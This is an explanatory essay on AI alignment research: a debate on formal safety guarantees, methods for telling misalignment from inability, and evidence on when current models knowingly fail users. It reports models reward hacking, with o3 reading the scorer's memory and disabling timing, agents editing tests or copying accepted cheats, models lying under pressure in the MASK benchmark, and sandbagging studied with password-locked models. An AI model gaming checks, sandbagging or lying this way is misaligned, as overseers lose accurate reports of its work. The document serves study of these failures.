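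Kosoy answered that the bound can check whether the protocol and the assumptions are together sufficient, and can guide the search for better ones, but can't show that the assumptions are realistic. That takes common sense and evidence from physics, cognitive science, evolutionary biology, experiments on machine learning and other sources. This is reasonable, and a written assumption is at least easier to criticise than one left implicit in the word "trying". But the hardest judgements, about whether the assumptions are realistic, still have to be made without a proof.

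Shah would have settled for less than a proof. It would have been enough for Kosoy to write down assumptions that Shah agreed were realistic and captured safety, well enough for a program to check whether a given AI was safe. The program could sometimes reject safe systems, as long as it wasn't too cautious. Shah thought regret bounds and assistance games make some progress but leave part of the problem to whoever has to specify the possible rewards and beliefs. He admitted that intent alignment also leaves part of the problem to whoever has to define "trying" or "corrigibility".

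He also doubted that proofs could cover systems anyone would want to use. Most existing guarantees relied on searching through every hypothesis, which is far too slow to be practical. Kosoy calls an algorithm weakly feasible if its running time grows at a manageable rate with the number of possible states of the world or the number of hypotheses, and strongly feasible if it grows at a manageable rate with the length of a hypothesis's description. Strong feasibility is a much stricter standard, because a description of 100 yes-or-no facts can pick out any of 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

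At the time of this discussion, the strongly feasible results covered only fairly simple kinds of hypothesis. Kosoy attributed this to theory lagging behind practice. Shah suspected a deeper obstacle, because a useful theorem about vision or language would have to include facts about the real world, which is too messy to describe. Kosoy thought a very abstract description would be enough. For example, someone might prove that the usual way of training a neural network efficiently learns any sufficiently smooth function. Whether smooth functions are good enough for superhuman performance would have to be answered separately. This makes the theorem possible, but it moves the messy facts about the real world into an assumption.

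### The bridge

Shah illustrated his worry with a bridge. An engineer considers wind, cars and so on, works out the largest force the bridge will have to bear, and proves that the bridge can bear it. The bridge then collapses from resonance, which happens when small pushes arrive in time with its natural swing. The proof was correct, but the engineer hadn't thought of resonance and so had underestimated the force.

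Kosoy replied that nobody has to think of resonance in advance, because it follows from the equations of motion of even the simplest oscillator. To build a good model, an engineer needs reasonable assumptions, not a list of everything that could go wrong. A proof that the bridge is stable under realistic assumptions about the size and timing of the forces would rule out collapse through resonance, even if the engineer had never heard of resonance.

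A standard calculation shows how much the choice of model matters. A steady force *F* bends a springy structure of stiffness *k* by *F*/*k*. If the same force pushes back and forth at the structure's natural frequency, the swing grows to about *F*/(2*ζk*), where *ζ* measures how quickly the structure's movements die down. For *ζ* = 0.01, the swing is 50 times as large as the steady bend. A bridge that can safely bear a steady force might therefore break under a rhythmic force one-fiftieth as large.

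Kosoy is right that an engineer who writes down the equation for a moving bridge doesn't need to anticipate resonance, because it follows from the equation. But an engineer who models the bridge as standing still will miss it, and nothing in the resulting proof will reveal the omission. Shah argued that bridges did fall because of resonance, so engineers at the time should not have been able to prove them safe. They would either have failed to find a proof or have found one that rested on unrealistic assumptions. He expected the same two possibilities for AI. Kosoy didn't deny that people had been careless with bridges, but she thought this didn't justify carelessness with AI.

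### Coins, and the cost of waiting for a better method

Even if Kosoy's method is more reliable, it may not be ready in time. Shah compared the two approaches to machines for watching a coin. Someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can't see the coin, but you can try to build one of two machines. The first is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. The second never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it before you need it.

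The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because a rare error only matters when the result is close. The second gives the right answer 75% of the time, because it is always right if you finish it, and if you don't, you have to guess and are right half the time. To match the first machine, you would need about a 93% chance of finishing the second.

Shah offered this to show that an imperfect method can be the better choice if it is much easier to develop, not as a realistic model of AI safety. To make the same point, he imagined that intent alignment might cut a 10% risk to 3%, while Kosoy's agenda might cut it to 1%. These figures were also illustrative, and he thought researchers could turn to the remaining risk after working out intent alignment.

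The example assumes that the errors are random, but Beta would choose them. If an opponent could choose one flip for the first machine to misreport, the machine would be wrong whenever the true result was 11 to 10. That happens about a third of the time, so the machine would be right only about 66% of the time, which is worse than the gamble on the second machine. Shah's argument is therefore strong when the flaws in an AI's motives or beliefs are accidental, but much weaker if something, including the AI itself, is searching for those flaws.

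### Why a sandwich needs no theory

The underlying disagreement is about mathematics. Kosoy values experiments but argues that only theory can show what people may safely infer from them. An engineer can test parts of a spacecraft on Earth, but needs theory to predict how they will behave on Mars. She thinks theory matters more when the stakes are higher and the project is less like earlier ones.

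Shah asked what *doesn't* need a mathematical theory. Kosoy said she had made a sandwich that morning without one. Shah replied that the ingredients had presumably been arranged slightly differently from any arrangement she had seen, so she must have extrapolated. He saw no difference in kind between this and the informal arguments people make about the risks of AI. He also doubted that programmers use mathematical models in her sense, since nobody proves a theorem before checking whether an item is in a list. Kosoy answered that she could turn her reasoning about a list into a proof if she had to. She said mathematicians work the same way, leaving out steps that any trained reader could fill in.

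She then wrote an essay on the question, arguing that mathematics has more precise terms than ordinary language and that people developed it to answer objective questions about the world, whereas language also developed to serve social purposes. Precision lets other people build on an argument without misunderstanding it, and lets the person making the argument see their own reasons, including biased ones that intuition would hide. Mathematics also gives people a better sense of which explanations are simple. For millennia people explained storms and diseases by the intentions of spirits, because an explanation with a person in it seems simple to a human brain.

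Kosoy adds that mathematics can produce exact numbers and run on computers. She doesn't expect exact numbers to matter much for alignment, where most quantities will be rough guesses.

The essay lists three relevant differences between making a sandwich and making AI safe. Making a sandwich resembles tasks people have done since prehistory, so someone from almost any culture could learn it quickly. A good sandwich also depends on human tastes, which human intuition judges well, whereas questions about what kinds of intelligent agent can exist are not specifically about humans. Finally, a cook can throw away a bad sandwich and try again.

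The last difference probably matters most. Kosoy herself notes that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is far from anything our ancestors did and isn't especially human-centred. It has still succeeded with only modest help from theory, because trial and error is easy with software. The same approach may work for safety if developers can recover from their mistakes with advanced AI. But if some mistakes are permanent, as Carlsmith also fears, developers will have to extrapolate from limited experience, which makes Kosoy's case for theory much stronger.

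The essay doesn't fully answer Shah's question. Kosoy's belief that permanent mistakes are likely is itself an informal extrapolation. She had told Shah that even finding out whether safety requires a theory would take a theory. He replied that people in AI safety had been arguing about such questions for years without one. She acknowledged that her essay was speculative and that, by its own standards, she should make its arguments rigorous with a mathematical theory. She later wrote that none of the main participants in the wider debate seemed to have changed their views much.

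### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy calls her research the learning-theoretic agenda. Much of the recent work concerns infra-Bayesianism, an approach to the problem that the world is too complicated for any of an AI's hypotheses to describe completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each outcome a single probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst one. In the earlier example, A thought there was a 70% chance that H wanted apples, so it should ask if asking reduced its utility by less than 0.3. If A could only narrow the chance to between 60% and 80%, it would plan for 60% and ask whenever asking reduced its utility by less than 0.4.

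The published results are mostly regret bounds for settings like this. In May 2024 Kosoy posted a master's thesis on infra-Bayesian bandits, which are problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. She thought the thesis was valuable mainly because it added confidence that the approach is viable. A joint paper in April 2025 gave bounds for a much broader class of decisions in which each model assigns a set of probability distributions to every choice. These theorems are about idealised learners and are still a long way from a guarantee for a large neural network that talks to people.

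Kosoy and her colleagues have also moved on to a newer alignment proposal, computational superimitation. Roughly, the AI would work out a person's goals and pursue them more capably than the person could. One critic complained that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped the group would not build a superintelligence after deciding alone that it had specified alignment correctly. This is awkward for Kosoy, because an important advantage of stating assumptions formally is that other people can check them.

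Kosoy replied, on behalf of CORAL, that she hopes to build a superintelligence on this basis, but only after the theory is much more developed. Researchers would first have to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, study what they imply and connect them to knowledge from other fields. They would also have to build scaled-down models and examine their inner workings with tools from the theory. Her last condition is that waiting for stronger evidence has become infeasible, because another project is about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and the other developers refuse to pause. She said that CORAL would publicly support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to itself. Without one, it would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she thinks will never come.

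## How inability can be told from unwillingness

Kosoy doubts that anyone could always tell whether an AI's motives or its abilities had failed, even with complete information. But researchers have devised experiments to try to tell which was at fault in particular failures. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early one. The paper is about OpenAI's Codex, a model that continued pieces of code. OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent.

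### A test for misalignment

Suppose a model gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A. The Codex paper counts the model as misaligned if two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of giving A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a task even if the ability has to be elicited by a better prompt, by further training on much less data than the original training used, or by a direct change to the model's internals. A researcher can also infer an ability from another task that requires it. For example, a model that can write a working payroll program for a firm that closes on public holidays must be able to skip public holidays.

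The experiment used 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex each problem preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

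The code Codex wrote after the correct examples showed that it could do better. The researchers assumed that a little further training would enable it to detect the instruction, but they did not report testing this. They concluded that Codex was misaligned. Because it had been trained to predict how a text continues, they thought it was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help.

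The main rival explanation is that seeing the buggy examples made Codex unable to write good code. The researchers considered this unlikely because the training data already included plenty of poor code with similar bugs. Their argument is sensible, but they didn't test it.

In the edited-test case, A is repairing the program and B is changing the 4 to a 5. A researcher could find out whether the assistant can repair the program by running the assistant many times, telling it that the bug concerns holidays, or giving it a few worked examples. To find out whether it can tell what the user wants, the researcher could describe one firm that closes on public holidays and another that works through them, and ask which file is wrong in each case. If the assistant can do both but still edits the test for the firm that closes, it is misaligned by the Codex paper's definition.

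Whether an assistant counts as misaligned depends on which better answer the researcher compares its answer with. An assistant that can't repair a program isn't misaligned for failing to repair it. But it may still be misaligned if it doctors the test, because the user would prefer an honest report of failure to a doctored test, and the assistant can probably write one.

The definition also counts some ordinary mistakes as misalignment. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, once with web search and once without. On one problem, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used the starting values in the prompt when it had no web search, but with web search it took different ones from a published paper. Opus could evidently do the calculation and could presumably tell which numbers the user wanted, so it meets both conditions.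 But "misaligned" is a strange word for an agent that copied the wrong numbers once. A researcher would need to know whether the mistake recurs.

The two conditions are meant to be sufficient for misalignment, not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet both may still be misaligned. For example, an assistant that can't find the holiday bug may still be aiming only to make the test pass.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

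Much of this reasoning depends on knowing what a model can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes two ways to misjudge this. A student who understands the material may freeze in an exam, while one who has memorised a textbook solution may do well until the problem changes slightly. She also describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. In a control experiment, it could answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording gave the answers away.

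An evaluator can guard against memorised answers by varying the task, such as by moving the holiday to another week. Abilities that a test fails to reveal are harder to guard against. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in one set-up and 99% in another. According to R&D World, the software used for the higher score preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model's abilities, or even its effort, for failures caused by how it was connected to the games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's abilities doesn't say how the evaluators elicited them, it is a claim about a testing configuration.

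To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by further training without the password.

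On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also improved the model on other kinds, even kinds locked with a different password. When the only demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but did not regain its full ability. If the researchers could at least recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the rest.

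These results indicate that further training is a good way to show that a model has an ability. They also suggest that it may fail on tasks that the model can do better than any person who could demonstrate them. For these tasks, evaluators may lack both good examples and a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would make this problem worse, because its scores would understate what it could do elsewhere.

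Failing to elicit an ability never proves that a model lacks it, because another method may succeed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. For writing code, only further training recovered the hidden ability of the paper's new kind of test model. In August 2026, however, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reported a form of steering that worked as well as further training on password-locked models. Someone who had tried only the older steering methods might have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the abilities.

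If researchers try to elicit an ability from a model and fail, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is stronger the more often the same method finds abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose. But success on those tests may overstate the method's reliability, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to elicit than abilities an ordinary model has but doesn't use.

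### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and teach the model the ability while trying to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to translate French words but includes a French–English dictionary. Further training can also teach the ability, and this is harder to notice. An assistant that repairs holiday bugs after ten worked examples probably had most of the ability already, but one that does so only after ten thousand may have learned it from the examples.

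Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They start from how surprised the model is by each right answer. If it gave the answer a probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer that it thought had an even chance carries 1 bit. Excess description length (EDL) is then

EDL = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) − *n* × *L*,

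where *s*ᵢ is the surprise at example *i* just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the average surprise at new examples once training is over. EDL estimates how much usable information the model took from the examples.

Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 1 bit per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93%. One model drops to 0.1 bits after ten questions, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. It may have needed only to learn what the task was. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 questions. Its surprise during training averages 0.55 bits, which is 0.45 above its final level, so its EDL is 450 bits. The two models had the same scores before and after training, but the one with the higher EDL learned far more from the examples.

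Evaluators have to decide how many bits of EDL count as teaching. A low EDL alone doesn't show that an ability was already there, because EDL would also be close to zero if the "right" answers were random and there was nothing to learn. Evaluators therefore also need to see a large improvement.

The same problem arises in finding out whether a model can tell what the user wants. Researchers can ask the model or train a probe, a simple program that looks for the information in the model's internal activity. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to test whether models register which abilities a request calls for, and found a gap between what the probes detected and what the models said. The paper cautions that the models might have said more with a different prompt. It also did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools, so a probe may find information that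 the model is unable to act on.

### Comparing a model with its own best

Once researchers know what a model can do, they can ask how much of it the model uses. Everitt and colleagues turned their definition of goal-directedness into a score:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its own abilities allow, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

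In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and its measurements of the blocks are unreliable. To estimate the full-ability result, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate the tower task by adding these recorded errors to the blocks' true heights and choosing the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. They repeat the simulation 10,000 times and average the true heights of the resulting towers.

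Suppose a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the simulation predicts an average of 17 cm for a model that measures well. If that model's towers average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. For a model that measures badly, the simulation might predict only 15.8 cm. If that model's towers average 15.8 cm, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's. The first model is meant to score lower because it measures well enough to have built taller towers, while the second did as well as its measuring allowed.

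None of the early-2025 models was clearly using its full abilities on the tasks that required measurement. On a task that required planning and building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored very high, so their mistakes on that task look like inability. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told its answer didn't matter. Neither message contained information about blocks, so at least part of the shortfall was probably not inability. But even with encouragement, Gemini fell well short of its predicted best.

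The method assumes that a model that can do each step can also combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked this by reading the models' working, and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. The researchers also ruled out the greater length of the combined task as an explanation.

A more serious difficulty is that the models may not do their best on the separate steps. A model that is careless everywhere will seem less able than it is, so its score will be too high. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly and answer briefly, and a model that takes only one measurement may be following that training. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not what else it is pursuing.

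A researcher could use the same approach on the coding assistant. Suppose the assistant finds 90% of such bugs when asked only to find them, and fixes 90% when someone points them out. If the two steps are independent, it should both find and fix about 81% of the bugs when asked to do the whole repair. If it repairs only 40% and edits the test in most of the other cases, inability at either step is a poor explanation for the gap.

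### Separating lies from mistakes

If the assistant falsely reports that it has fixed the program, it may be lying or it may believe the report. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it has no reason to say anything else. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false. It lies if it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept the statement.

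The procedure has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model for the fact three times. For yes-or-no matters, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
3. A second model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers.

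The benchmark doesn't record a lie if the model avoids the question under pressure or gives inconsistent answers to the neutral prompts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six categories needs no neutral prompts, because the prompt gives the model the true facts before encouraging it to mislead the user.

Ten well-known models of the time lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of about 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86% of them. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 84% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. These checks are evidence that the benchmark isn't mostly detecting ignorance, although differences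 of a few percentage points between models mean little.

The lying rate still depends partly on ability, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs about half of the facts and lies about half of those, for a lying rate of 25%. Another has consistent beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about 40% of those, for a rate of 36%. The second model has the higher rate but is less inclined to lie when it has a consistent belief. This affects comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models passed the consistency check more often. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem in some analyses by leaving out facts about which a model has no consistent belief.

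MASK also doesn't separate dishonesty from obedience. The pressure to lie often comes from instructions, and the test builds the intent to mislead into the situation rather than measuring it in the model. A model that writes a false press statement because its operator wants one is lying to the public, but it may be trying to do what the operator wants, so it could be aligned in Christiano's sense. Evidence that a model lied rules out a mistake, but it doesn't establish whose wishes the model was serving.

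### Steady errors and random ones

Running a model many times can help to distinguish slips from fixed habits. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, adapt a standard method from statistics, which divides error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Hägele and colleagues usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and measured its incoherence, the share of its total error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. An incoherence of 0 means the model goes wrong in the same way every time, and 1 means its errors point in no consistent direction.

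Two hypothetical models, Steady and Random, count the working days in five weeks, two of which include a public holiday. Steady always ignores holidays, so it is right about three weeks and one day too high for the other two. For each week, Random is right 60% of the time, one day too low 20% of the time, and one day too high 20% of the time.

| Average over the five weeks | Steady | Random |
|---|---|---|
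| Wrong answers | 40% | 40% |
| Bias² | 0.4 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 1 |

For each holiday week, Steady's average answer is 1 day too high, so its squared bias is 1, which averages to 0.4 over all five weeks. Random's errors average to zero, but each wrong answer is off by 1 day, so its variance is also 0.4. An ordinary test would give the two models the same score.

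Random and Steady would need different remedies. Averaging ten of Random's answers cuts the variance to a tenth, or 0.04, but averaging ten of Steady's changes nothing. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers OpenAI's o4-mini gave to science questions, variance likewise fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is often impractical for agents, which can't take back an action and try again.

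Inability can cause bias as well as variance, because a gap in knowledge can produce the same wrong answer every time. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, but Steady's bias may come from not knowing about public holidays. A researcher could test this by giving Steady a list of holidays. If it then counts correctly, it lacked information. If it doesn't, the researcher still has to check that it can use such a list.

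Hägele and colleagues propose dividing bias further into a part that comes from a model not doing what its training rewarded and a part that comes from the training rewarding the wrong thing. This helps in deciding whether to blame the developer's choice of reward, but the first part would still mix gaps in knowledge with wrong aims.

Variance doesn't rule out a wrong aim either. An assistant might edit tests only when a user mentions a deadline. If the prompts in an experiment mention deadlines at random, this habit will look like random variation. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes. Both objections seem fair if someone uses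 the measure to infer a model's aims.

The result also depends on what the researcher records. In their coding experiments, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each program passed. If all 30 programs a model writes fail a test, there is no variance on that test, even if each program fails for a different reason. Someone who recorded the code itself would see a lot of variation.

Measuring bias also requires a known right answer. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. The method is therefore least useful where people don't agree on what the model should have done, such as when they are unsure what the user wanted.

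### When the grader is wrong

All of these methods compare a model's work with some standard, and the standard can be mistaken. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several of their physics problems wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. With web search, its final score was 49 out of 50.

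Two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer. The one problem Astra missed depended partly on a loose use of terms, and no other agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, so when an agent solved a problem only with web search or only without it, the difference may have been due to chance.

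Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in an answer key are wrong. On 100 questions, a model that gets 60% right will have about 2.4 correct answers marked wrong, in addition to its 40 real mistakes, so about one in 18 of its recorded failures will be false. A model that gets 98% right will have about 3.9 correct answers marked wrong and only 2 real mistakes, so about two-thirds of its recorded failures will be false.

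When a correct answer is wrongly marked as a failure, the model can look unwilling rather than unable. If it gives that answer in every run, it will seem to have a steady bias, and the researcher may be able to show that it could have given the "preferred" answer. A lenient grader makes the opposite mistake when it passes code that satisfies the tests but doesn't work.

Judging the edited test requires deciding which standard is right. If the firm had started working through public holidays, 5 would be the correct count and the test would be out of date. An assistant that knew this would have been right to change the 4 to a 5, as long as it told the user.

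## What current models know when they fail their users

A coding assistant that changes the expected answer in a test from 4 to 5, so that its faulty code passes, may know that its user wanted a working program. The argument that an AI can know what people want and not care shows only that this is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model knew, and the answer varies a good deal between kinds of failure.

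### What o3 said about its own cheating

The clearest early evidence that a failing model understood its user comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR had been giving tasks in programming and AI research to OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program worked out the right answer in advance, checked o3's answer against it and timed the run. o3's program searched the scoring program's memory for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

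METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR concluded that such models understand what users want but seem misaligned with it. It contrasted them with an older system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and collected points instead of finishing races. That system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

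Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to another task and ran o3 20 times with each. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, even when told to solve the task the intended way. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when told that the task would help scientists whose research had real consequences, although METR expected the model to notice that this story was contrived.

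How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. o3 could read the whole scoring program for the research tasks, which may have drawn its attention to the loopholes. Those tasks may also have been harder. If so, a lack of ability helped determine when o3 cheated, even if it knew that it was cheating.

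METR also considered a more charitable explanation, that models treat the tests as a game in which unorthodox solutions are part of the challenge. This is plausible for some tasks, but it fits badly with ten answers in a row that the plan was not what the user intended.

### Whether o3's answer shows what it knew at the time

o3 gave its answers after it had written the plan. By then it was reading a finished plan and judging it, and another model reading the same text could probably have reached the same verdict. The answers are good evidence that o3 *could* tell what the user wanted from what it had done. That is enough for the Codex paper's definition of misalignment, which requires only that a model be capable of making the distinction. They are weaker evidence that o3 made it while writing the program. Someone who rereads an angry email the next morning may see at once that it was unkind,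 without having noticed the night before.

The question may also have prompted the answer, since people seldom ask whether a plan matches the user's intention unless they suspect that it doesn't. One control would be to ask o3 the same question about ten honest solutions. Its "no" about the cheat would be good evidence that it knew it was cheating if it said "yes" to all ten, but very weak evidence if it said "no" to eight of them. o3 doesn't always confess, though. On some of the tasks where METR thought it had cheated, it reliably answered that it had done what users wanted. Those answers may have been sincere, in which case o3 had misunderstood the tasks.

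Text that a model writes while acting is better evidence. o3 put a comment in its cheating program explaining that the program would return the stored answer if it found one, and otherwise run the real calculation. It could hardly have written this without distinguishing runs by the scorer from ordinary use.

METR also built a classifier that estimates how likely a model's reasoning is to involve reward hacking. OpenAI ran it on o3's hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries, then sent METR the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 random ones. In the high-scoring cases, METR found that o3 reasoned about the hack in much the same way as in its visible output. Reasoning that mentions a hack shows that the model had noticed it, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't knowingly hacking, because a model need not write down everything that affects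 what it does.

### What stricter instructions changed

Zhong and colleagues altered programming tasks so that a model can pass only by breaking its instructions. A model that passes may still have misunderstood those instructions, so the researchers compared four versions of them on short puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass every test, so using a trick to pass could be defended as obeying. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found flawed tests, and not to shape its code around them.

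With either of the two loosest versions of the request, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The wording did not significantly change how well the models did on the original puzzles, so the stricter version had not made them better at programming. GPT-5 seems to have been unsure whether the user cared more about the tests or the written description, and a clearer request settled it. That explanation doesn't work as well for o3, which still cheated on a third of the puzzles when given the same request.

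On tasks from real software projects, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. GPT-5 had followed such an instruction on the puzzles, so it probably did not simply misread this one. Part of the reason may be that models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback after each failed submission, so stopping to explain did not end the task. Giving GPT-5 a way to end the task had far more effect than the stricter wording.

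Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a task was in its original form, the more often models cheated on the impossible version. If models cheated only because a task was beyond them, they should cheat most on the hardest ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a hard task a model may need to understand a lot of code even to find a shortcut. Gui, by contrast, found that models looked for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems, but looking for an answer takes much less understanding than writing code that tricks a test.

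### Agents that copied an accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could see without changing the models. The 17 experiments used ImpossibleBench puzzles that had a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

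Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The rule and the model's training were the same in both cases, but the record may have shown the agents how to cheat as well as changing their aims. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat was an example of code that passed. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference.

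Other experiments show that approval mattered too. Vaid told some lone agents only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. They had no cheat to copy, but 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such message. Vaid also tested adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, although agents could still copy the code. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives more weight to these comparisons because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.

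The agents could also have made an honest mistake about the rule. A new employee who sees managers approve work that breaks a written rule may conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. The agents probably didn't overlook the rule, since 82% still cheated after a teammate posted a warning that named both the faulty test and the rule. But when the record showed the same cheat without a label, only 20% cheated after the warning, so the agents may have taken the acceptance as a sign of what the operator really wanted. A message from the operator saying that the rule applies even to accepted work would test this. If most agents still cheated, a mistake about the operator's wishes would be a poor explanation.

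Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a record of an accepted cheat, so seeing one doesn't make every capable model cheat. Anthropic's other models may not all behave this way. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Right reasoning, wrong action

Sometimes a model works out the right action and then does something else, with nothing obvious to gain. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game with several buttons that pay different random amounts. The player has 50 presses and wants the largest total, so it has to find a good button without wasting too many presses on bad ones. A well-known method called UCB calculates a value for each button and presses the one with the highest. In its standard form,

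Value = average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number on that button. Suppose that after 40 presses, the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 20 presses, and the green one has paid 0.3 over 5. Red's value is about 1.11 and green's is about 1.51, so the player should press green, because it knows less about it. An untried button has an unlimited bonus, so it comes first.

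Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to write out the method, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when it did, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) and the right button only 21% of the time. These two choices can differ only when the right button is one it hadn't tried, so Gemma's main mistake was to avoid unfamiliar buttons.

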